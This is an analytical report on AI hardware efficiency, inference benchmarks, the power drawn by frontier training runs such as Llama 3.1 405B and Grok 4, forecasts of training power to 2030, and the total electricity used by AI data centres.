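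This trend is based on chips purchased rather than chips released, so popular chips have more weight. That is partly why it is faster than the long-run trend for new chips, which Epoch AI earlier estimated at about 30% a year. Another reason is the period covered, in which performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A trend fitted to one slow period and one jump is of little use for predicting the next few years, when growth will depend on how Nvidia prices Rubin.

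The number format also affects this trend, even though Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations to avoid that. The H100 and B200 score the same in any format because their speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. But the B300's 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, so its score depends on the format. Its score in Epoch AI's table matches its 4-bit rating. With the 8-bit rating, the B300 offers about 12% less performance per dollar than the B200, and the same twelve-quarter fit gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

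That lower rate is still within Epoch AI's interval. Buyers who run models at 4 bits have good reason to prefer the higher rate, but for developers who train at 8 bits, 40% is closer to the improvement they got for their money.

### Why delivered efficiency differs from rated efficiency

Utilisation stays well below 100% because a chip's arithmetic units often wait for data from the chip's own memory or from other chips.

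Memory is the main limit in inference. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory and perform about two operations per parameter. An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one 8-bit parameter, so serving a single user would leave its arithmetic units idle nearly all the time. Operators therefore process many requests together, so that each parameter read serves all of them. Keeping the arithmetic units busy takes about 150 simultaneous requests on an A100 at 16 bits, 300 on an H100 at 8 bits and 470 on a B300 at 4 bits. The number has risen because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Rubin's faster memory brings it down to about 400.

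Combining requests has a limit, because the chip also stores intermediate results for everything a user and the model have written so far. This cache is different for every conversation, so reading it for one user doesn't help another. When conversations are long, the caches fill the memory and the arithmetic units have to wait for data, no matter how many users there are.

Training suffers less from this, since the model processes many tokens of known text at once. But thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, and the slowest chip holds up the rest. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) puts typical utilisation at 35–50% for well-optimised workloads and as low as 10–20% for others. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it trained on H100s.

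Links between chips matter because large models don't fit on one chip. Nvidia's NVLink moves data between H100s seven times as fast as the standard PCI Express connection. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investor's analysis, cites measurements in which a B200 running DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

The rack doesn't always have an advantage, though. In Nvidia's own table of benchmark results, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, B200s running DeepSeek R1 averaged about 7,300 tokens per second each in an eight-chip server and 6,800 in a rack. The table lists an accuracy target for those tests but no limit on response time. Fast links probably matter most when each user needs a quick answer, because the chips must then split the work on a small number of requests.

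By its specifications, the B300 should be 50% faster than the B200 at 4 bits and no faster at 8 bits. In the same table's four pairs of results for the text models DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss 120B, it was 19% to 28% faster per chip, about half the gain that its 4-bit rating implies.

Software can change a chip's delivered speed without any change in hardware. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on one model between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source program. This 19-fold gain would appear in an efficiency trend based on measured speeds but not in one based on data sheets.

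### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI now has a second measure of chips that takes memory and links into account. Li (2026) introduced it as the Inference Performance Index on 9 November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many agentic inference requests a chip can serve at once. In agentic inference, a model works through a task in many steps, such as writing and testing code, and keeps a growing record of what it has done. The index's unit is the GB300-equivalent, by analogy with H100e (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable*, 2026).

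The index combines a chip's properties by modelling one standard workload. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary, describes a workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for number formats with fewer bits. A chip with too little memory scores badly however fast its arithmetic is, because it can hold few of these long sessions.

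By this model, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s (H100s with more and faster memory), although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, 1.7 times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory. This eightfold gap comes from several advantages that reinforce each other. Storing a model at 4 bits halves the space it takes up, and fast links let 72 chips share one copy of it, so each chip has more memory left for sessions. The GB300 has twice the H200's TDP, so its advantage per watt is about fourfold.

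*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to all the chips in Epoch AI's sales data. The stock's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes mainly from Blackwell, which made up 50% of the stock's 8-bit speed in mid-2026 but about 73% of its inference capacity. Blackwell chips therefore had 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of 8-bit speed as the rest of the stock.

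The published 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about which chips were sold and how many, but not the greater risk that the workload model is wrong. When Epoch AI checked that model against measurements with Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If the workload model overrates all chips equally, the growth estimate is unaffected. But if it overrates only Blackwell, by a factor of two, the estimate would fall from 4.6-fold to somewhere above 2.9-fold, depending on how much Blackwell capacity already existed in 2025. The evidence for faster growth in inference capacity is good, but the 4.6 figure is much less certain than the published interval implies.

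Growth at this pace is also unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier. As with H100e, growth in the stock tends towards growth in additions, so the stock's annual growth factor should fall from 4.6 towards 3.3. The next generation is also a smaller step. In Epoch AI's model, Rubin has 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300, or 1.3 to 1.7 times as much per watt, depending on which power report is right.

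For the initial training of a language model, the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit speed is a better guide to the growth in capacity than the 4.6-fold figure, with the usual allowance for utilisation. Training benefits less from larger memories because it doesn't normally involve a quarter of a million cached tokens for every thousand new ones. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is a partial exception because producing the attempts is itself inference. A developer that uses much of its computing for this stage would see growth somewhere between the two figures.

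### Measured benchmarks

Benchmarks on real hardware avoid the assumptions in data sheets and models, but each result holds only for the conditions of the test. InferenceX is the broadest benchmark for inference. SemiAnalysis runs it with open models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others, and explains the rules in *About InferenceX*. The test scripts are public, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat a test. The agentic version replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including the pauses between turns, for at least 15 minutes. The results include tokens per second per megawatt and joules per token, with power readings from the chips.

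InferenceX is run independently, which is a strength, although it uses Nvidia's program to generate the test traffic. The benchmark can't measure how the closed models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic perform on those companies' own software, and it doesn't cover training.

Companies can also choose which of its results to advertise. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reprints Nvidia's claim, based on InferenceX data, that the GB300 has up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. Nvidia cites another test, AA-AgentPerf by Artificial Analysis, for a gain of up to 20-fold. AA-AgentPerf counts the coding agents that a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting targets for response time. The estimates of what a watt gained between Hopper and the GB300 now range from 1.3-fold to 50-fold:

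| Measure | GB300 compared with Hopper, per watt |
|---|---|
| Rated speed, both at 16 bits or both at 8 bits | 1.3 times |
| Rated speed, 4 bits against 8 bits | 3.8 times |
| Inference Performance Index, divided by TDP | 4 times |
| AA-AgentPerf | up to 20 times |
| InferenceX | up to 50 times |

Differences in what equipment the power figures cover explain only a small part of the range. A larger part arises because the 50-fold gain is a maximum, quoted as "up to". The largest ratios occur where users demand fast answers, because Hopper's eight-chip servers perform especially badly under that condition. A data centre with a mix of work would gain less than 50-fold, but for agentic work the gain is probably well above the 1.3-fold implied by same-format ratings.

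Results from MLPerf Endpoints, a new inference benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, show how much throughput depends on load. Chip makers and other companies submit their own results for peer review, and they may tune their systems separately for each level of load. Nexithon Technologies quotes two results from November 2026 for Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804, or 161 per user. Total throughput differs 61-fold, so a figure for tokens per watt means little unless the load is stated.

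MLPerf Training, from the same consortium, is more relevant to frontier developers. It measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality. In the main division, all submitters use the same model and data but choose their own hardware and much of the software. The quality target makes the benchmark a useful check on number formats, because a format that speeds up arithmetic but spoils learning won't reach the target quickly. Submitters can also measure power, but this is optional and most don't. The runs are short, often minutes or hours, and use systems that their owners have tuned for the test. They don't measure how much time a cluster of 100,000 chips loses to breakdowns and restarts over several months.

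The Green500 has the longest record of measured efficiency but is the least useful of these benchmarks for AI. It ranks the world's fastest publicly listed supercomputers by operations per second per watt. The operators, mostly research institutes and government laboratories, submit results from a standard program that solves a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. AI companies have little reason to take part, so most frontier clusters don't appear. JEDI, a German system with Hopper chips, led the list in 2024 with about 73 billion operations per second per watt, whereas the H100's 8-bit rating is 2,830 billion per watt of TDP. Nvidia has since cut 64-bit speed from 67 trillion operations per second in the H100 to about 1.3 trillion in the B300, to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic. A data centre full of B300s would score less than 1 billion operations per second per watt on the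 Green500's test, far below older systems that are much worse at AI.

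## Frontier training runs and the power they draw

A frontier training run, one of the largest up to its date, uses tens of thousands of chips to train a single model, often for about three months. It usually draws its electricity at one site, which is why power companies pay attention to such runs. Developers rarely publish enough information to calculate how much power a run drew. The best-documented large run dates from 2024, and estimates for the bigger runs since then involve a lot of guesswork.

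### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in a family of open models, in July 2024. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training cluster and how fast its chips ran. The model card, a fact sheet Meta publishes with the model, gives the total chip time.

| Quantity | Published value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion |
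| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s |
| TDP per chip | 700 watts |
| Chip time | 30.84 million hours |
| Speed per chip | 380–430 trillion operations per second |
| Utilisation (16-bit) | 38–43% |

The training compute is six times the parameters times the tokens, as in the rule given earlier. Dividing it by the chip time gives the average speed of a chip over the whole run:

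> 30.84 million hours × 3,600 = 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
>
> 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.11 × 10¹¹ ≈ 342 trillion operations per second

This is 35% of the H100's 16-bit rating, a little below the 38–43% that Meta reports. Part of the gap is lost time, because Meta's range describes the cluster while it was working. Meta says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. In one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, nearly nine times a day, and 419 of those stops were unexpected. Most of the unexpected stops came from faulty hardware, and a single failed chip can force all 16,384 to restart.

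The rule of six also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for this model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the rule gives. This correction raises the average speed to about 372 trillion operations per second. Allowing for 10% lost time raises it to 413 trillion, well inside Meta's range. The published figures are therefore consistent if Meta included the same extra work when it calculated utilisation.

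The power calculation starts from the number of chips:

> chips: 16,384 × 700 watts = 11.5 MW
>
> servers: 16,384 × 1,275 watts = 20.9 MW

The second line uses the power rating of Nvidia's standard eight-chip server. Epoch AI puts the run at 22 MW, including cooling and other equipment. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, uses about 1,500 watts per H100 in a large cluster, which would put the run at 25 MW. The run therefore needed about twice the chips' combined TDP.

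If all 16,384 chips had worked throughout, the run would have taken 78 days. EPRI gives 90 days, which fits with Meta using only 8,192 chips for part of the run. The length doesn't affect the energy estimate, because the chip-hours are known. At full TDP, the chips alone would have used 21.6 GWh. If the servers drew 76% of their rating, the upper limit Newkirk and colleagues measured for average draw, they would have used about 30 GWh. Adding 10–30% for cooling and electrical losses gives a total of 33–39 GWh.

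Meta's emissions figure for Llama 3.1 405B probably covers the chips and little else. The model card attributes 8,930 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent to the model, based on the local grid. Dividing that by the chips' 21.6 GWh gives 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour, a plausible value for grid electricity. For the previous generation, Llama 2, Meta left out networking, the rest of the server and cooling, according to a passage from its paper reproduced in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Using the servers' 30 GWh instead would raise the Llama 3.1 figure by about 40%.

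Power draw also swings widely around the average. When all the chips pause together, for instance to save a copy of the model, demand can change by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta says pushes the limits of the grid.

### Less complete records from 2025

No frontier run of 2025 or 2026 seems to have a public record as complete as Llama 3.1's. ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*, a third-party record of Meta's model card for the next generation, Llama 4, lists 7.38 million GPU-hours and 1,999 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. If the chips were again H100s, they would have used 5.2 GWh at full TDP, a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

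That total can't include Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta only previewed. Epoch AI estimates that training Behemoth took 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew 43 MW. To perform that many operations in 7.38 million hours, the H100s would have had to average 99% of their 8-bit rating, far more than any large run achieves. No chip-hours have been published for Behemoth, the one run of frontier size.

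The training run for Apertus 70B, which Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, was much smaller. Epoch AI lists it at 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 5.5 MW. If each operation took as much energy as it did for Llama 3.1, the run needed about 7 GWh, or 55 days at full power. Similar figures are not available for estimating the energy used to train the largest models of 2025.

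### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. A year later it was still the largest known training run in the world, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 13 times Llama 3.1 405B.

xAI has not published the chip time for Grok 4. Epoch AI started from what is known about its predecessor, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. This gave 246 million H100-hours, from which Epoch AI estimates 310 GWh of electricity and a cost of $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. A slide at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that both models had the same amount of pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. If so, the increase came from reinforcement learning, and its size is the hardest part to pin down.

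Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 246 million chip-hours, as for Llama, gives 565 trillion operations per second per chip. That is 57% of the H100's 16-bit rating, much higher than the 30–40% that EPRI considers typical for large runs, but only 29% of its 8-bit rating. The estimates are easier to reconcile if xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which it has not confirmed.

The chip-hours give only a rough estimate of the training compute unless the number format is known. At 30–40% utilisation, 246 million chip-hours would give 2.6 to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits and 5.3 to 7.0 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. Epoch AI's estimate falls near the lower end of the 8-bit range.

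The chip-hours are uncertain too. According to EPRI, xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s, possibly for around 120 days. That would be 288 million chip-hours, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was supposedly the larger run. Either Grok 3 used fewer chips or trained for less time, or the Grok 4 estimate is too low. Epoch AI's table of training power lists 110 MW for Grok 3, compared with EPRI's 150 MW. At Llama's power per chip, 110 MW corresponds to about 82,000 H100s, which suggests that Grok 3 used fewer chips. The estimate of Grok 4's training compute could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

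A training run's power draw depends more on the number of chips than on the number of operations. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 chips during 2025, and EPRI says it is unclear how many were online when xAI trained Grok 4. With 100,000 chips, the run's 246 million chip-hours would take 102 days and draw an average of 126 MW. With 200,000 chips, they would take 51 days and draw 252 MW. The energy used is the same in both cases, so it is safer to quote than the power draw.

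Comparisons with everyday consumption can mislead if they don't distinguish electricity from total energy use. Epoch AI says that training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At 310 GWh, that is 78 megawatt-hours per person, around six times US electricity consumption per head, so the comparison only works if it includes petrol, heating and all other energy. If it counted only electricity, the town would have about 26,000 people.

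### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. EPRI uses a rate of 4.2-fold a year, which covers frontier models of every kind since 2018. The power needed for training has grown only about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI bases that rate on 45 models that were each among the ten largest at release, and other ways of choosing the models give rates between 1.8 and 2.2.

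Its table contains these examples:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.8 |
| PaLM 540B | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 22 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 110 |

Individual runs vary widely around the trend. Google's PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but drew less than half the power. Between GPT-3 and Grok 3, compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year and power by a factor of 1.9 a year.

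Epoch AI attributes the gap to three changes over the past ten years. The yearly rates below follow from its ten-year factors.

| Change | Over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient hardware | 12-fold | 28% |
| Number formats with fewer bits | 8-fold | 23% |
| Longer training runs | 4-fold | 15% |
| All three together | 384-fold | 81% |

Dividing 4-fold growth in compute by 1.81 gives 2.2-fold growth in power, close to the measured rate. Using 5-fold growth in compute gives 2.8-fold, which is too high. The 5-fold rate applies to language models since 2020, so it doesn't belong in a calculation with factors that cover a longer period and other kinds of model.

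Longer training runs reduce power but not energy, because they spread the same work over more days. The other two changes reduce both. Number formats can't shrink much further, and without their contribution, power would grow 2.7-fold when compute grows 4-fold.

Most of the growth in training power came from using more chips, as power per chip rose by only a few percent a year over the whole period. Power per chip has risen faster recently. The B300's TDP is twice the H100's, so a cluster of 100,000 B300s needs more than the 150 MW that a cluster of that size needed in early 2025.

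### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest single training run would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The simpler of their two methods assumes that the power of the largest runs will keep growing at its historical rate of 2.2-fold a year, which gives about 4 GW for 2030.

The other method forecasts the causes separately:

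> growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

EPRI assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The low value is the average of two historical trends for chips, and the high value adds a doubling over five years from the move to 8-bit training. Run length grows by 10% to 20% a year. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each input thousands of times and calculates the growth in power for each draw. Median growth in power is 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results lie between 2.2 and 2.9.

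The projection also depends on its starting point. EPRI mentions a baseline of about 100 MW in early 2025, but growing 2.9-fold a year from there for five years would give 20 GW, not the 16 GW at the top of the published range. The published range matches a start at 80 MW, the value of EPRI's fitted trend line at the beginning of 2025. Grok 3 was already at 110 to 150 MW by then. Starting from 150 MW, the same growth rates would give 8 to 31 GW.

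The next table starts from 80 MW, uses the midpoint of each range as the central value, and changes one input at a time. The last two rows use historical growth rates for run length, which EPRI considers too high for the future.

| Assumption (yearly growth) | Growth in power | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Central values: compute 4.2-fold, efficiency 42%, run length 15% | 2.6-fold | 9 GW |
| Compute 3.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 4 GW |
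| Compute 4.9-fold | 3.0-fold | 19 GW |
| Efficiency 33% | 2.7-fold | 12 GW |
| Efficiency 52% | 2.4-fold | 6 GW |
| Run length 10% | 2.7-fold | 11 GW |
| Run length 20% | 2.5-fold | 7 GW |
| Run length 26% | 2.3-fold | 6 GW |
| Run length 50% | 2.0-fold | 2 GW |

Within EPRI's ranges, growth in compute changes the forecast most, by a factor of nearly five. But the forecast exceeds the historical trend mainly because EPRI assumes that run length will grow more slowly. Training runs for notable models have become 26% longer each year since 2010, and those for frontier models about 50% longer each year since 2018. If frontier runs kept lengthening at that pace, the largest run in 2030 would need only about 2 GW.

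EPRI has good reasons to expect slower growth in the length of training runs. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days, and if that length grew 50% a year, runs would last more than two years by 2030. A study by Sevilla and colleagues, which EPRI cites, found that no run should exceed 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Developers that release a new model every few months have reason to stop well before that. At 15% annual growth, runs would last 200 days in 2030.

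Training compute depends partly on run length. A developer that can't train for longer may use less compute instead of building a bigger cluster, so power won't necessarily grow faster. EPRI acknowledges this, which is why it shows the historical trend as a more cautious forecast. The lower end of the range therefore seems more likely than the upper end, unless developers treat 4-fold growth in compute as a target they must meet.

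The forecast also leaves out limits on electricity supply. Epoch AI says the lower end fits with data centres companies have already announced, and that the upper end may not be feasible. A 16 GW training run would use more than 1% of US generating capacity.

### The case for slower growth

The best evidence for a slowdown is that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, probably took much less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's list of the largest runs, gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. EPRI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is half as high, but still three times the figure for GPT-5. OpenAI has published neither number, but if the estimates are even roughly right, a developer can improve its best product without a larger training run.

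One explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extra computing during inference, when the model is in use, improves their results a lot, so a developer may gain more from that than from a bigger training run. EPRI doubts that this will stop the growth of training. Reasoning models need reinforcement learning, which also improves with scale, and a better-trained model needs less computing per answer. GPT-5 is one case, and developers may return to larger runs once they learn to scale up reinforcement learning.

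Better algorithms have a similarly ambiguous effect. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks. Training it took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's compute, and drew about 3 MW. According to EPRI, such improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. So far developers have used the savings to build better models, and all the big US cloud companies increased their AI investment after DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

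Cost is a firmer limit. The cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and EPRI puts xAI's original Memphis cluster at $7 billion. After five more years at that rate, a single cluster would cost more than $500 billion. Epoch AI notes that the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and that for scaling to continue, the industry would have to add total computing capacity faster.

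The same limit appears in the share of the world's AI chips that a training run occupies. In early 2025, a run on 100,000 H100s occupied about 1.4% of the stock. At EPRI's central growth rates for compute and run length, the largest run five years later would need about 65 million H100e. If additions to the stock keep growing 2.5-fold a year, that would be about 8% of all AI chips, or 4% if the switch to 8-bit training doubles each chip's useful speed. One company could perhaps devote that share to a run, but several could not comfortably do so while also serving customers and running experiments. Experiments take up more of a developer's compute than final training runs do.

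EPRI expects compute to stop growing 4-fold a year, almost certainly by the 2030s. If compute instead grew 3-fold a year from the start, with the other central values unchanged, the largest run in 2030 would draw about 1.7 GW.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A training run that draws several gigawatts can be spread across multiple data centres. Usually, each site gets a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After every step, the sites combine their results so that all the copies stay identical.

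Llama 3.1 gives an idea of the traffic this would involve. Each training step processed 16 million tokens and took about six seconds on 16,384 chips. Meta combined the results as 32-bit numbers, one per parameter, which add up to 1.6 terabytes. Two sites sharing such a run would have to send each other that amount every six seconds, which takes a connection of about 2 terabits per second. The distance would add little delay, because a signal crosses several thousand kilometres of optical fibre in a few hundredths of a second. Building enough fibre and keeping all the sites running at once is harder.

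EPRI reports that Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models in data centres in different metropolitan areas, and that Google has built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. Anthropic said in 2025 that frontier training would need 5 GW by 2027, spread across connected sites, though it gave no concrete plan. The 5 GW figure is several times EPRI's forecast for the same year.

Splitting a run across sites makes it easier to find grid connections, because no single site needs all the power. It doesn't reduce the total power needed and may increase it slightly, because chips wait longer for each other. It also doesn't solve the problem of cost. Companies still plan individual sites of more than 1 GW, perhaps because places with good grid connections are still available.

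### The missing figures for 2026

As of October 2026, there was no known public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released that year, and there is little sign that this has changed. On 1 December 2026, the latest model in Epoch AI's table of training power was still Apertus, from September 2025. However, the table only lists models whose power Epoch AI can estimate, and a separate estimate may exist elsewhere.

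Developers have commercial reasons to withhold such numbers, and both methods of estimating training compute need some disclosure. For Grok 4, Epoch AI could rely on public statements about the preceding model and its cluster. Extrapolating from a known run to each later model means assuming another scale-up, but GPT-5 shows that the next model may be smaller.

The small number of known large runs also suggests that many are missing. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI projected from trends at the time that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The June 2026 list of the largest runs contains three: Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Either developers have trained far fewer large models than projected, or outsiders can no longer estimate the compute used for most of them.

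This makes it hard to tell whether growth has continued. If training compute had kept growing 4- to 6-fold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.4-fold a year. The available data fit both possibilities, so the 5-fold trend describes the period up to mid-2025, and applying it to later dates is extrapolation.

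The capacity of data centres is easier to observe from outside than the power a training run draws. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold a year, about as fast as the historical growth in training power. EPRI's rates imply that the largest run in October 2026 would draw between 320 and 520 MW. The largest sites had reached around 1 GW by then, enough to supply such a run. But the size of a run can't be inferred from a site's capacity, because the operator may divide the chips among many jobs, or connect them to chips at other sites for a run too large for any one site.

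## The electricity used by all AI data centres

Estimates of the electricity that all AI data centres need together start from either the number of chips sold or energy statistics. Chip sales give a power capacity, while energy statistics give the electricity consumed in a year, usually by all data centres, including those not used for AI.

### 10 GW of chips and 30 GW of data centres

On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI gave a figure of over 10 GW for the world's AI chips. Eight days later, it put the power capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW, which seems to contradict the earlier figure.

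Most of the difference comes from what the figures cover. The lower one is the combined TDP of the chips alone. The higher one is Epoch AI's estimate of facility power, which multiplies the chips' TDP by 2.5.

Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW of chips, about 20% more than 10 GW, probably because the two estimates are for different dates. The database had only partial data for the last quarter of 2025, so for the 30 GW estimate Epoch AI assumed that sales kept growing at their average rate since early 2024. The stock grew by about 20% in that quarter, from 16.5 million to about 20 million H100e. The match between the two 20% figures may be partly luck, because "over 10" is imprecise.

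News reports made the two figures harder to compare. The Decoder described the 10 GW as roughly twice what New York City consumes, while Epoch AI compared the 30 GW with New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Epoch AI puts the city's peak demand at 11 GW, so the chips' maximum draw of 10 GW is about equal to the city's peak. The Decoder's comparison is correct only if "consumes" means the city's average over a year.

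### Why the multipliers differ

Epoch AI's statements imply several different ratios of facility power to chip TDP. The table applies each to the same 12 GW of chips.

| Basis | Multiplier | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres draw "roughly twice" the chips' TDP | 2.0 | 24 GW |
| Epoch AI's chain of factors, peak PUE of 1.2 | 2.1 | 25 GW |
| The same chain, peak PUE of 1.3 | 2.3 | 27 GW |
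| The same chain, peak PUE of 1.4 (GPUs take about 41% of site power) | 2.44 | 29 GW |
| The January estimate | 2.5 | 30 GW |

The 2.5 figure is 2.44 rounded up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives "roughly twice" as a rule of thumb, without a calculation. Dividing 30 GW by 10 GW gives a multiplier of 3, but this doesn't describe any actual data centre because the two figures cover different sets of chips.

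Cooling explains most of the remaining spread. Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4 is the average of 1.44 from an Uptime Institute sample of data centres above 30 MW and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI warns that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. The 99 AI sites in its own data centre database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. If those sites are typical, 27 GW is a better estimate than 30 GW for the end of 2025.

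The other factors in the chain describe Nvidia's GB200 systems, but Epoch AI applies them to every chip sold since 2022. For the H100, the rated power of Nvidia's standard server would raise the multiplier to 2.9, whereas EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per H100 in a large cluster would lower it to 2.1.

Allowing for the three-month lag between sale and installation also lowers the estimate for the end of 2025, to about 25 GW if the 2.5 multiplier is kept.

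The total has grown since then. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) put it at "tens of gigawatts" in mid-2026 and again compared it with New York State's peak. That comparison was probably out of date by then. The extrapolation used earlier for the chip stock implies that makers sold about 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026. If those chips drew as much power per unit of computing speed as the B300, they added about 7 GW of TDP, or 17 GW of facility power, which would bring the total to 45 to 50 GW.

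### The International Energy Agency's estimate

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, estimates data centres' annual electricity consumption by modelling their equipment, because few operators publish meter readings. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, the key input is the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, adjusted for demand and supply constraints. The model treats accelerated servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips, separately from conventional ones, then adds the electricity used by other IT equipment, cooling and the rest of the building.

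The data file for the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) lists installed capacity, PUE, consumption and load factor, which is average draw as a share of capacity. If the capacity refers to IT equipment, the four are related as follows:

> consumption = capacity × load factor × PUE × 8,760 hours

The IEA's estimate for 2024 is 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousands of GWh), about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, an increase of 17%. The newest projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, almost the same as the 945 TWh projected a year earlier. Investment has grown a lot since then, but the IEA thinks that shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment make much faster growth before 2030 less likely. It is very uncertain about later years, and the alternative cases in its 2025 projection range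 from about 700 to over 1,700 TWh in 2035.

Spread evenly over the year, 485 TWh is an average draw of 55 GW:

> 485,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW

The 55 GW is the average power that all data centres actually used over 2025, including those that host websites, store files and run companies' accounts. The 30 GW of AI capacity is the most that AI facilities could draw at the end of a year in which their capacity more than doubled. The two figures therefore do not show that AI accounts for more than half of data-centre electricity.

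A fairer comparison needs the AI part of the 485 TWh. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that the consumption of AI-optimised data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030 and that of conventional ones will rise by 40%. Only one split of the 2025 total fits those factors and the 2030 projection. If A is the consumption of AI-optimised centres in 2025:

> 3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950, so A ≈ 170 TWh

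AI-focused data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, an average of 19 GW and 35% of the electricity used by all data centres. Rounding in the factors could move this estimate by about 20 TWh either way. The IEA reports that consumption by AI-focused centres grew 50% in 2025, which implies about 113 TWh in 2024. AI-focused centres therefore accounted for about four fifths of the year's growth in data centre consumption, while consumption by conventional centres grew only about 5%.

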